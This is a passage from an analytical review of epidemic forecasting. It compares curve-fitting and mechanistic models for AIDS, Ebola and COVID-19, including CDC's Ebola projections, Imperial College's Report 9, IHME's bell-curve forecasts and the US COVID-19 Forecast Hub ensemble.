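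Curve-fitting could also overestimate the AIDS epidemic. In 1986 the US Public Health Service extrapolated from reported cases and projected 74,000 new ones for 1991, with a range of 46,000 to 92,000. Its yearly projections add up to about 267,000 cases by the end of 1991, but CDC had received reports of only 206,000 by then. Late reporting explains some of the gap. New infections among gay men had also fallen sharply from the mid-1980s, which took years to affect AIDS cases because of the long incubation period. CDC's later projections fell towards the actual numbers as estimates of infection and incubation improved, according to *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, a 1993 review.

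Forecasts that included an incubation period could still be wrong. Nishiura also examines a Japanese forecast built on HIV reports from 1985 to 1992. About one AIDS patient in five had been diagnosed with HIV before developing AIDS, so the forecasters assumed that doctors had diagnosed one HIV infection in five. They multiplied reported infections by 5.1, extended them along a straight line, and applied a distribution of incubation times. The result was too high for all three groups: heterosexual men, heterosexual women, and men who have sex with men. The incubation step was mechanistic, but the infection estimates it used came from a poorly supported ratio and an extrapolated line.

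Forecasters continued to use the bell curve. IHME used one for its first COVID-19 forecasts, and *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* (2020) used Farr's ratios to forecast a large worldwide fall in cases and deaths by 10 June 2020. New cases were still rising worldwide on that date.

### Ebola in West Africa

By the early 2000s, modellers were using mechanistic models during outbreaks as well as after them. They modelled foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2001, SARS in 2003 and pandemic influenza in 2009 while each was spreading. Their most widely publicized projection before COVID-19 came in September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

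*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) described EbolaResponse, a CDC spreadsheet model. This compartmental model divided infectious patients into three groups by how well others were protected from them. The table gives the model's infection rates and the share of Liberian patients in each group. The averages in the last row are the reproduction numbers these figures imply, with each patient infectious for six days.

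| Patient's situation | People infected per day | Over six days | Share in August 2014 | Share in the control scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.02 | 0.12 | 10% | 25% |
| Home or community, with precautions and safe burial | 0.03 | 0.18 | 8% | 45% |
| Home, without effective isolation | 0.3 | 1.8 | 82% | 30% |
| Average number infected by one patient | | | 1.5 | 0.65 |

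On these figures, the epidemic stops growing once about half of patients are isolated. With 70% isolated, it shrinks about as fast as it had grown.

Meltzer and colleagues projected that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. They thought the true number of cases was about 2.5 times the reported number, which raised the projection to 1.4 million. They also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if the share of patients in isolation rose to 70% by late December. Each month of delay in expanding treatment units would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak.

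The factor of 2.5 was uncertain. It came from comparing the model's figure for hospital beds in use on one day in August with experts' estimates of the actual number.

The projection that assumed no change was close to simple exponential growth. The two countries had 2,914 reported cases at the end of August, and doubling them every 20 days gives about 400,000 by 20 January. The model slowed the spread as infected people had fewer susceptible contacts, but this had little effect until 40% to 50% of the population had caught the disease. The mechanism mattered much more for the control scenario, because a curve fitted to past cases cannot show what happens if more patients go to hospital.

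The model was accurate over short horizons. Eleven days after the last data used to fit it, its projection was 9% too high for Liberia, and after sixteen days it was 7% too low for Sierra Leone. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, although their own covered almost five.

CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the projections without change with reported cases up to 27 December 2014, before any correction for underreporting:

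| | Projected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. Chretien and colleagues (2015) reviewed 66 modelling studies in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* and found that most forecasts were far too high.

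### Can a no-change projection be wrong?

As a forecast, CDC's figure for Liberia was 28 times too high, but CDC did not present it as the likely outcome. AP reported that CDC's director, Tom Frieden, said on the day of release that he was confident the worst projections would not come true. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that these would become very unlikely as aid arrived. In *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*, Viboud, Sun and colleagues (2018) credit the early projections with helping to bring about the response that ended the epidemic. They add that nobody can check the projections directly, because there was no West Africa without intervention to compare with. Relias Media, a health-care trade publisher, reports that some people thought officials had stoked fear to win support.

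In January 2015 the blog emptywheel argued that CDC's projection with intervention had been successful and that the press had ignored it. That projection was nearly 10,000 reported cases by 20 January. Whether it was close depends on which countries it covered, and CDC's paper is inconsistent about that. The caption refers to Liberia alone, which had 8,012 reported cases by late December, but the text refers to Liberia and Sierra Leone together, which had 17,421.

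Conditions did change, so the outcome can't refute the no-change projection, but it can help show whether the assumption was realistic. Weekly cases in Liberia peaked in mid-September, shortly before CDC released its projections, and the treatment units built by American troops began opening only in November. Much of the early slowdown must therefore have had other causes, probably including safer burials, local control efforts and people avoiding contact with the sick. CDC's scenario excluded changes in community behaviour as well as new aid, so even if its arithmetic was right, it was a poor guide to what Liberia faced without foreign help.

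In Sierra Leone, control measures should have kept cases below the no-change projection, but reported cases exceeded it by 24%. Better reporting could explain this, since CDC later lowered its correction factor for underreporting in the country from 2.5 to 2.0. Multiplying the projection by 2.5 and the reported cases by 2.0 gives about 19,000 cases for each, so the projection was not an exaggeration.

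CDC issued new projections in January 2015, this time with a range. The low end assumed that a tenth of unisolated patients would move into safer settings every 30 days. It projected 13,500 reported cases in Sierra Leone and 4,600 in Guinea by 20 March. The actual numbers were just under 12,000 and about 3,400, so transmission had fallen faster than in even the more hopeful scenario.

A mechanistic model can respond to such changes if modellers keep correcting it. In *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014) updated their model with new case counts each week, and by late October they had found some evidence of slower growth in Liberia. The evidence was still ambiguous in November, when *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* reported that models differed on whether Liberia's epidemic was slowing.

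### False precision

Many Ebola modellers fitted cumulative case counts with deterministic models, which give one course of events for each set of parameters. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) argued in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* that fitting models this way makes forecasts look much more certain than they are.

If a clinic reports five cases too many in the first week, only that week's count is wrong, but the cumulative count stays five too high in every later week. A standard fitting method treats these repeated errors as independent. The cumulative count is also much smoother than the weekly counts, so the fitted curve passes close to the points and the noise seems small. A deterministic model also leaves out chance, such as whether one patient infects nobody or ten people. These chance events accumulate in a real outbreak, so a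 forecast range should widen as the horizon grows.

King and colleagues compared fits to weekly and cumulative counts on simulated 39-week outbreaks, running 500 simulations at each of three levels of reporting noise. They chose the true reproduction number themselves, so they could check the estimates against it. Both kinds of fit gave roughly the right value on average. But with cumulative counts, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

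Althaus (2014), in *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus*, fitted an SEIR model to the Ebola epidemic and estimated the reproduction number in Guinea at 1.51, with a 95% interval of 1.50 to 1.52. That range is implausibly narrow given the poor data and the uncertainty about how the virus was spreading.

As an alternative, King and colleagues fitted an SEIR model with random events to weekly counts. Its forecast range for Sierra Leone was much wider. They could also compare outbreaks simulated from the fitted model with the real one. The simulated counts varied more from week to week than the reported counts in Guinea and Liberia, a sign that the model was missing something. One possibility was geography, because the disease was spreading in scattered hotspots while the model assumed that everyone in a country mixed evenly.

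Including random events in a model improves the range it forecasts, but does not make the distant future predictable. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (2019) scored forecasts that a London team had made during the Ebola outbreak around Sierra Leone's capital. The ranges were reliable one or two weeks ahead, but less reliable further ahead.

### The RAPIDD challenge

The Ebola forecasts were hard to compare because modellers had used different data, dates and assumptions. In late 2015 RAPIDD, a research programme run by the US National Institutes of Health, therefore held a contest to forecast simulated epidemics. The organizers generated four outbreaks with an agent-based model, which simulated individual people in Liberian households, then removed some records and added reporting errors. The first outbreak had detailed, fairly clean data, and the data got worse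 in the second and third. The fourth also had poor data, and was the only outbreak that control measures failed to contain.

Eight teams forecast each outbreak at five points in time. Their models ranged from a two-parameter logistic curve to an agent-based model. Several teams used SEIR models, some with a transmission rate that could drift over time. The table shows mean absolute percentage errors for weekly cases one to four weeks ahead.

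| | Outbreak 1 | Outbreak 2 | Outbreak 3 | Outbreak 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | 10 | 27 | 36 | 15 | 30 |
| Middle of the teams' errors | 24 | 48 | 63 | 24 | 40 |
| Worst team | 64 | 84 | 156 | 60 | 83 |
| Simple average of the forecasts | 13 | 39 | 51 | 16 | 30 |
| Weighted average | 9 | 40 | 46 | 13 | 27 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 31 | 37 | 124 | 35 | 57 |

The baseline predicted each week's cases from the previous three weeks. The weighted average, which gave more weight to teams that had done well at earlier points, had the smallest overall error. This kind of ensemble was safer than choosing one team, although the best team beat it in the second and third outbreaks, and the baseline also beat it in the second. The organizers calculated the weighted average only after the contest, but they did not use later outcomes to set the weights.

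Complexity did not distinguish the accurate models from the inaccurate ones. The two most accurate teams both let the reproduction number change over time and fitted their models only to recent data. One of these models, from Imperial College London, had two parameters, as did the logistic curve, which came last. The logistic team fitted its curve to the whole outbreak from the first week, so its result may reflect the choice of fitting period as much as the lack of a mechanism. Adding one parameter, which allowed early growth to be slower than exponential, improved that team's forecasts considerably. The agent-based team finished in the middle, but it was the only one that consistently supplied forecasts for individual counties.

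Viboud and colleagues also had forecasters fit the model that had generated the outbreaks to its own noisy data, without telling them its true settings. The error was still 24%, only slightly less than the ensemble's 27%. The comparison isn't exact, because these forecasters knew the model's geography but lacked the situation reports given to the teams. Even so, most of the remaining short-term error seems to have come from noise, chance and the difficulty of estimating parameters, which a better account of Ebola transmission would not have removed.

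Errors in forecasts of an outbreak's final size ranged from 260% to 800% at the first forecast point, but were typically 10% to 20% by the second, just before the peak. The teams were also overconfident about weekly cases. Ranges meant to contain half the outcomes contained 39% on average. The logistic team, which came last, had some of the narrowest ranges.

The teams misjudged the course of the fourth outbreak, although it looks easy in the table. Their forecasts of its peak were typically off by eight weeks, while the median error in the other three outbreaks was zero. Reporting noise and chance had produced a brief dip in cases around the fourth forecast point. Most teams took the dip for a real decline in transmission and forecast that the epidemic would soon end, but it was still growing. The model that had generated the data also failed to predict the renewed growth.

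In the fourth simulated outbreak, mechanistic models carried forward a false decline and projected that the epidemic would end too early, as Farr's bell curve had done for AIDS. CDC made the opposite error in Liberia. It carried forward the transmission rates of August 2014, so its projected epidemic kept growing long after the real one had slowed. Viboud and colleagues suggest testing which models still include renewed growth among their possible outcomes while reported cases are falling.

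## Spring 2020: the Imperial College and IHME models

In March 2020 two research groups published COVID-19 models that soon influenced policy in Britain and the United States. A team at Imperial College London simulated infection person by person, while IHME in Seattle fitted a bell curve to deaths. The Imperial team's best-known figures assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, whereas IHME tried to forecast what would actually happen.

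### Simulating a whole country

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, published on 16 March, adapted a simulation that they had built to plan for pandemic influenza. They used census data to give each simulated person a home and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. An infected person could pass on the virus at home, at school or work, or through chance contacts in the area, and each of these settings accounted for about a third of infections. The main inputs were:

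| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number at the start | 2.4 (also tried 2.0 to 2.6) | Early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan |
| Average time between one infection and the next | 6.5 days | Assumptions about when people are infectious |
| Share of infected people who need hospital care | 4.4% | Chinese cases, adjusted for age |
| Share of hospital patients who need critical care | 30% | Early reports from Britain, China and Italy |
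| Share of critical-care patients who die | 50% | Clinical opinion |
| Share of all infected people who die | 0.9% (range 0.4% to 1.4%) | Chinese cases, adjusted for age |

They introduced infections from early January and adjusted the number until simulated deaths up to 14 March matched the real ones.

Ferguson and colleagues projected that 81% of the population would catch the virus if there were no control measures and no change in behaviour, a scenario they called unlikely. About 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

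These totals depend little on the details of the simulation. For a reproduction number of 2.4, the simple SIR formula predicts that 88% of people will eventually be infected, not far from the simulation's 81%. Multiplying Great Britain's 65 million people by 81% and then by the 0.9% fatality rate gives about 470,000 deaths. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) also remark in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* that the main conclusions were not especially surprising, since the disease killed about 1% of the people it infected.

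The detail mattered more for comparing policies, each of which was a set of assumptions about contacts. Under general social distancing, for example, people had 25% fewer contacts at work, 75% fewer outside home, school and work, and 25% more at home. The table gives the results for Great Britain with a reproduction number of 2.4. The ranges under suppression depend on how many intensive-care cases the government waits for before imposing distancing.

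| Policy | Deaths | Peak intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation for three months: patients isolate, their households quarantine, over-70s keep their distance | About 250,000 | About a third as many |
| Suppression: patients isolate, households quarantine, everyone keeps their distance | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| Suppression with schools and universities closed as well | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

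Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive-care beds in an emergency, so even the best mitigation policy would have overwhelmed its hospitals. The death estimates for suppression cover two years, with distancing switched on when cases rose and off when they fell. In the runs with all four measures, distancing was in force for more than two-thirds of that time.

Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. They had reached this view only in the previous few days, when experience in Italy and Britain led them to double their estimate of intensive care demand. Britain went into lockdown a week later, on 23 March. Rice and colleagues point out that Report 9 had not specifically modelled that lockdown.

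### Rerunning Report 9

The Imperial team did not release the original code, but worked with Microsoft and others on a new version called CovidSim. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files for recreating the report's tables. These files received a certificate of reproducibility. Rice and colleagues also obtained essentially the same results. Runs that differed only in their random numbers varied by about 5% in total deaths and about five days in the timing of the peak.

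Rice and colleagues then compared CovidSim with deaths in Great Britain during the first wave, simulating all four suppression measures for three months from late March. The simulations matched the deaths best with a reproduction number between 3.0 and 3.5, above the range in Report 9, and an earlier start to the epidemic. They suggest that British cases may have been doubling every three days in early March, whereas Ferguson and colleagues had introduced infections at a rate that doubled every five days. Over two weeks, cases that double every three days multiply by 25, compared with 7 if they double every five.

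Rice and colleagues say that CovidSim would have produced a good forecast if it had started with a reproduction number of about 3.5. But they chose that number after seeing the death counts, and matched the simulation to total deaths on 9 April. They acknowledge that they might also have fitted the data by changing other inputs. Their test therefore shows that the model could reproduce the first wave, which is much easier than forecasting it.

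Report 9's tables also gave single figures that did not show how uncertain the forecasts were. With all four measures and the earliest trigger for distancing, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths. CovidSim has 940 inputs, though many, such as those for vaccination, were not used here. Varying 19 influential inputs within plausible ranges, over about 3,000 runs, gives nearly twice as many deaths on average, and five or six times as many in some runs. Three inputs account for about half of the variation: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of distancing on contacts, and the delay before patients isolate. The true death toll was still well above the range of these runs, because they kept the reproduction number fixed at 2.4 and started the epidemic too late.

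Report 9 also contained a surprising result about schools. The mitigation policy in the table halved total deaths, but closing schools as well reduced them by only about 30%, so roughly 100,000 more people died. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern and explained it in steps:

1. Closing schools greatly reduces the first wave, so most young people remain susceptible.
2. When schools reopen, the virus spreads among the young.
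3. When the over-70s stop distancing soon afterwards, many people are still infectious, and a more deadly wave begins among the old.

A single bell curve cannot produce later waves like these. But the school result depends on there being no vaccine, because in the mitigation scenarios the epidemic ends only when enough people have been infected. Ferguson and colleagues expected a vaccine to take at least 12 to 18 months. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, so postponing an infection could prevent a death. The school result therefore follows from the model's assumptions but is a poor guide to what closing schools did in the real pandemic.

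### A bell curve for deaths

IHME began issuing forecasts on 25 March. Its researchers were sceptical of SIR models that ignored changes in behaviour, because these implied millions of American deaths, whereas Wuhan had stopped its outbreak with confirmed infections in less than 0.5% of its population. So they fitted a curve directly to reported deaths, which they considered more reliable than reported cases when tests were scarce.

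Aravkin, a member of the IHME team, describes the method, called CurveFit. For each state or country, it fitted cumulative deaths with the S-shaped curve that results from adding up a normal distribution. Daily deaths then follow a bell curve, as in Farr's law:

deaths on day t = H × e^(−(t − T)²/(2σ²))

Here H is the number of deaths on the peak day, T is the date of the peak, and σ is the standard deviation, which sets the width of the curve. The total number of deaths is the area under the curve:

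total = H × σ × √(2π), or about 2.5 × H × σ

If deaths peak at 2,000 a day and the standard deviation is 12 days, the total must be about 60,000, half before the peak and half after. On this curve, the rise and the peak determine the decline. The table compares it with an invented alternative in which deaths halve every four weeks after the same peak.

| Weeks after the peak | Bell curve | Halving every four weeks |
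|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,010 | 1,410 |
| 4 | 130 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 4 | 710 |
| 8 | 0 | 500 |
| All deaths after the peak | 30,000 | 81,000 |

With the slower decline, the whole epidemic kills 111,000 people instead of 60,000, even without a second wave.

In late March, most states were far from their peak, so their own data could not determine the curve. IHME used data from 27 American states and 44 places elsewhere, and relied especially on Wuhan, the only one with a completed epidemic. It compared places by when they introduced four measures: school closures, business closures, stay-at-home orders and travel restrictions. IHME measured a state's delay by counting the days between reaching 0.31 deaths per million and bringing in these measures. A day with no measures in force counted in full, a day with one as 0.67 of a day, a day with two as about 0.33, and a day with three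 or four as zero. A longer delay moved the state's peak later in some versions of the model and raised its death toll in others, by an amount based mainly on Wuhan.

The researchers called these weights arbitrary. They also assumed that every state would adopt any missing measures within a week and keep them in place throughout the epidemic. They later extended the week to three weeks.

### IHME's forecasts and the American death toll

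In its first forecast, IHME predicted that 81,114 Americans would die of COVID-19 over the following four months, with a 95% range of 38,242 to 162,106. Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) reported that deaths were expected to peak at 2,271 a day on 15 April. A single bell curve with this peak and total would have a standard deviation of about 14 days. IHME expected fewer than 10 deaths a day by the first week of June.

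The forecast then rose, before a revision in early April cut it by more than 10,000, to 81,000, as the Washington Free Beacon's *A Popular COVID-19 Model Just Got Rosier* reported. The later figures in the table come from the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster*. The official count on 4 August was roughly 156,000.

| Date of forecast | Deaths by early August | Difference from the count |
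|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 81,000 | 48% too low |
| Early April, before the revision | More than 91,000 | About 40% too low |
| Early April, after the revision | 81,000 | 48% too low |
| Late April | 60,000 | 62% too low |
| 4 May, with a new model | 135,000 | 13% too low |
| Late May | 132,000 | 15% too low |

The first forecast got the peak nearly right. Daily deaths levelled off at a little over 2,000 in mid- to late April. They then fell much more slowly than a bell curve would, and rose again in the summer as the virus spread in the South and West.

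More data made IHME's forecast worse during April. About 30,000 Americans had died by the middle of the month, when daily deaths were levelling off. The model fitted a bell curve, on which half of all deaths occur by the peak, so it forecast a total of about 60,000. The official count passed that figure around the end of April, three months before the date the forecast was for. The first 95% range had included the eventual count, but the range had since narrowed to between 30,000 and 126,000, which did not include it. IHME also wrongly projected in April that deaths in California would stop by 20 May.

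### Next-day deaths

*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) tested how well the IHME model predicted each state's deaths for the next day. The paper compared the model's 95% ranges with reported deaths and did not examine the model's assumptions. If the ranges were right, reported deaths should have fallen outside them in about 5% of states.

| Day forecast | Deaths below the range (% of states) | Deaths above the range (% of states) | Total outside (%) |
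|---|---|---|---|
| *Initial model* | | | |
| 30 March | 47 | 26 | 73 |
| 31 March | 16 | 51 | 67 |
| 1 April | 37 | 39 | 76 |
| 2 April | 29 | 22 | 51 |
| *April versions* | | | |
| 4 April | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| 8 April | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| 13 April | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 17 April | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 April | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 29 April | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| *Major revision in early May* | | | |
| 2 May | 47 | 8 | 55 |

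IHME's initial uncertainty ranges were far too narrow. According to Aravkin, IHME had calculated them from how precisely the data determined the curve's parameters, a method that assumes the curve has the right shape. IHME also fitted cumulative deaths, which King and colleagues had shown during the Ebola epidemic can produce false precision. In early April the team began basing the ranges on the model's measured errors. They repeatedly fitted the model to part of the data and measured how far it missed the rest. Stoto had used a similar method for population projections.

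Coverage improved in April, but mainly because the ranges became much wider. Marchant and colleagues found that the central forecasts did not become more accurate, and were somewhat worse on 4 and 13 April. They questioned whether such wide ranges could help a government plan hospital supplies.

The May revision narrowed the ranges again, and its forecasts for the first few days were mostly too high. IHME had begun to smooth the death counts before fitting them by repeatedly averaging each day with its neighbours, so one day's count could affect estimates up to ten days before or after it. The new ranges described the smoothed trend, but Marchant and colleagues scored them against raw daily counts, which fluctuate when offices report late. The May forecasts would look better if scored on weekly totals. But hospitals have to cope with the patients who actually arrive, so a range for the smoothed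 trend understates the risk to hospitals.

A one-day test also can't show how good a four-month forecast is. It can show that the ranges are too narrow, but the bell curve's most serious error was in the long decline, and that error hardly affects a next-day forecast.

### Critics and defenders

In mid-April, Jewell and colleagues, researchers at Imperial and the University of California, Berkeley, criticized the IHME model in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They called it "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis", as quoted in Quartz's *What the IHME Covid-19 model can and can't tell the US*, and warned that an appearance of certainty is seductive when people are desperate to know what will happen. In its review, *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, Johns Hopkins University's Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium objected that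 the approach could not easily capture a slow decline in deaths or a resurgence, both of which later occurred in the United States.

Even without a mechanism, the model could still be useful for short-term forecasts. Erin Mordecai, a disease ecologist at Stanford University, told the Center for Health Journalism that curve-fitting can work well for predicting hospital needs in the near future. She was concerned that it could not account for changes in behaviour, such as people going out again after a lockdown.

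Aravkin says that IHME originally built the model to estimate when each place would peak, so that hospitals could prepare for a surge in demand for equipment. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a paper by the IHME team, explains that planners needed to know the most likely course over the coming weeks and would also want to prepare for the high end of the range. The University of Washington's own hospitals used the forecasts when planning a temporary 65% increase in bed capacity.

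This defence is reasonable on timing, since the national peak came close to the forecast date, but the bed forecasts were less successful. IHME first projected a national shortage of 64,000 beds, then substantially lowered its estimate of demand in an early April release, reprinted in Caldwell Journal's *New IHME COVID-19 Forecasts Find Lower Hospital Bed Need* (2020). Christopher Murray, IHME's director, said in the release that the forecasts were becoming more accurate as data accumulated, but the forecasts of total deaths soon became less accurate.

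IHME also defended its forecasts by saying they assumed social distancing would continue. That assumption failed, because many states began to reopen in late April and May, and several had never ordered people to stay at home. But that failure cannot explain most of the early error. COVID-19 deaths usually came several weeks after infection, so reopening could have added few deaths before the middle of May. By then the death count had passed 81,000, and later that month it was nearing 100,000, more than any of the earlier central forecasts in the table. Daily deaths had fallen more slowly than forecast even while most restrictions were in force.

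The assumption of social distancing also covered less time than the forecast. The North Carolina figures reprinted by the Caldwell Journal gave 522 deaths by 4 August, "assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Someone who believed the epidemic would be over by June had little reason to ask what would happen when people met again. Some critics told the Center for Health Journalism that the model's optimistic forecasts had encouraged politicians who wanted to reopen early. If so, the forecast helped undermine the distancing it assumed, whereas a frightening projection, such as CDC's for Ebola, can help prevent the outcome it describes.

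### From curve-fitting to a hybrid

IHME first tried to fix its bell-curve model. Aravkin explains that some places had wider or lopsided peaks, so the team added together several bell curves with staggered dates. The combined curve fitted past data better and allowed a slower decline. But each added curve still fell quickly, and the forecasts assumed that distancing would continue. An update on 17 April also estimated when states might be able to ease some measures.

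On 4 May IHME replaced CurveFit with a hybrid model that used a fitted curve for its first stage and an SEIR model for its second. Unlike a bell curve, an SEIR model allows deaths to rise again if people have more contact. IHME also began using data on people's movements, and attributed the higher forecast partly to that data and to better data on deaths, hospital admissions and cases.

The jump from 60,000 to 135,000 forecast deaths in a few days shows how strongly the old forecast had depended on the shape of the curve. But the new total was also easier to forecast, because about 69,000 Americans had already died. The new forecast implied 66,000 more deaths by 4 August, and there were about 87,000. It was 13% too low for total deaths, but 24% too low for the deaths still to come.

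On 29 May IHME changed the first stage again, replacing the bell curve with a spline, a flexible line made of joined segments, which described how cumulative deaths in each place had risen with cumulative cases. The SEIR stage stayed the same. By then, after about ten weeks of forecasting, IHME had moved from curve-fitting to a mechanistic model with a fitted curve as its input. IHME later ranked this version among the more accurate models in its own comparison.

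### Which figures can be scored

Ferguson and colleagues' figure of 510,000 deaths is a scenario projection, like CDC's no-change figure for Ebola. People did change their behaviour, so the much lower death toll of the first wave doesn't refute it. But we can't credit the projection with preventing the whole difference, because people would have changed their behaviour even without a lockdown. Pant and colleagues' result about models that leave out this response suggests that 510,000 overstates how many people would have died in Britain if the government had done nothing.

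However, its inputs can be checked separately. If Rice and colleagues are right that the reproduction number was above 3, an epidemic with no change in behaviour would have infected more people than Report 9 projected and, at the same fatality rate, killed more. The report gave 410,000 deaths for a reproduction number of 2.0 and 550,000 for 2.6. The fatality rate matters even more, because deaths rise in proportion to it. Its stated range of 0.4% to 1.4% would put the total between about 230,000 and 790,000.

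The suppression scenarios provide a better test because Britain did introduce similar measures. With all four measures in place, the highest total in Report 9 was 51,000 deaths over two years, but more than 100,000 people had died in the United Kingdom by the end of January 2021. However, Britain started from a larger epidemic than Ferguson and colleagues had assumed, and it relaxed and reimposed restrictions on a different schedule from theirs. The report's lowest figures were far too low as a guide to what would happen, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the error came from the model and how much from the policy.

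IHME called its figures forecasts, offered them as the most likely outcome, and attached dates and probability ranges, although they also depended on an assumption and could be read as scenario projections. That assumption was fairly close to what most Americans were living through in April. An evaluator can therefore score the first several weeks with little dispute, and the bell curve was already failing by then. Scores for June and July are harder to interpret because they also include the effects of reopening.

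## COVID-19 forecasts one to four weeks ahead

Forecasts of the next few weeks raise fewer such disputes, but evaluators still need a copy of each one saved before anyone knew the outcome. In April 2020 CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a public archive for this purpose, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Universities, companies, government agencies and individuals submitted forecasts every week in a standard format. The hub combined them into an ensemble, which CDC used in its public statements. According to the hub, the news site FiveThirtyEight also used its data.

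### Forecasts of deaths

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored the hub's forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasts came from 28 models and covered 55 locations (the states, the District of Columbia, three territories and the country as a whole), for a total of 556,050 predictions. The hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for any change in policy or behaviour, but most teams made assumptions about both. Only seven models explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

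The naive baseline predicted that deaths would stay at last week's level, with a range based on past weekly changes. For each model, Cramer and colleagues calculated a weighted interval score relative to this baseline, adjusted because some teams had skipped difficult weeks or places. A score below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. The table shows results for the 50 states from a selection of models.

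| Model | Method | Relative score | Outcomes inside the 95% range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combines the submitted forecasts | 0.61 | 90 |
| UMass-MechBayes | Compartmental model with Bayesian fitting | 0.63 | 93 |
| Karlen-pypm | Transmission equations whose rates stay constant for long periods | 0.64 | 86 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Neural network | 0.75 | 84 |
| JHU_CSSE-DECOM | Machine learning on county data | 0.75 | 80 |
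| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical time series | 0.78 | 77 |
| IHME-SEIR | Fitted curve feeding an SEIR model | 0.79 | 59 |
| LANL-GrowthRate | Statistical model of growth | 0.85 | 83 |
| Baseline | Repeats last week's number | 1.00 | 88 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | Skewed bell curve | 1.13 | 51 |
| UMich-RidgeTfReg | Regression on earlier counts | 1.18 | 63 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | SEIR model with unreported cases | 1.37 | 31 |

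Seventeen of the 26 models from outside teams beat the baseline, which repeats last week's number. The hub's ensemble also beat it, making 18 of 28 models when the baseline itself is included in the total. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, however, found that most of the 22 individual models it covered in 49 states did worse than a naive baseline. The share that beats a baseline evidently depends on the choice of models, dates, scores and baseline.

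The two best individual models were mechanistic. The next five, with scores from 0.72 to 0.75, included machine-learning models that did not simulate infection. UCLA's model was also mechanistic but was among the worst, and its 95% ranges contained the outcome only 31% of the time. Scores varied much more within each type of model than between the best models of each type.

Robert Walraven's model was the closest to IHME's original bell curve, although its curve could rise and fall at different speeds. Its central forecasts had 3% less error than the baseline's, but its overall score was worse because its ranges were far too narrow.

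Additional data did not guarantee accuracy either. Four of the seven best individual models used other information, such as people's movements, as well as counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths, while three used only counts of this kind. Cramer and colleagues point out that researchers could not tell from the hub's forecasts which features made a model accurate, because the teams' models differed in many ways and nobody resubmitted the same model with one feature removed.

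For all models together, the error was about 76% higher four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The error of the baseline, which assumes no change, rose faster, from 35.8 to 70.1, because a flat forecast misses by more the longer a trend continues. The best model's error rose from 24.9 to 39.9. Models became more useful relative to the baseline at longer range, with 19 beating it four weeks ahead, compared with only 11 one week ahead.

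### Why the ensemble did well

The ensemble had the best overall score and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It ranked in the top half of models for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, although it made the best forecast less often than any other model. Its lead over UMass-MechBayes was small, but nobody could have known in advance which individual model would do best over the next year and a half.

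The hub combined the submitted forecasts at each of 23 points in the probability distribution, at first by taking their mean and from late July 2020 by taking their median. The median is less sensitive to an extreme forecast. If five forecasts are 80, 95, 100, 120 and 400 deaths, their mean is 159 and their median is 100. Replacing the 400 with 4,000 would raise the mean to 879 and leave the median unchanged.

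A European hub made the same change a year later, switching from the mean to the median in July 2021 after a few very unusual forecasts had made its ensemble's ranges extremely wide. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, by Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, reports on the hub's forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. In their comparison of several ways to combine the models, using the median instead of the mean mattered most, and giving more weight to models with a good record mattered less. The ensemble scored better than 83% of the individual models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths.

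Combining models does not always work, however. The worst relative score for American deaths, 3.17, belonged to one team's own ensemble. Its 95% ranges contained 87% of outcomes, so a few very bad forecasts probably account for most of its poor score. An ensemble also can't correct a mistake that all its members share.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

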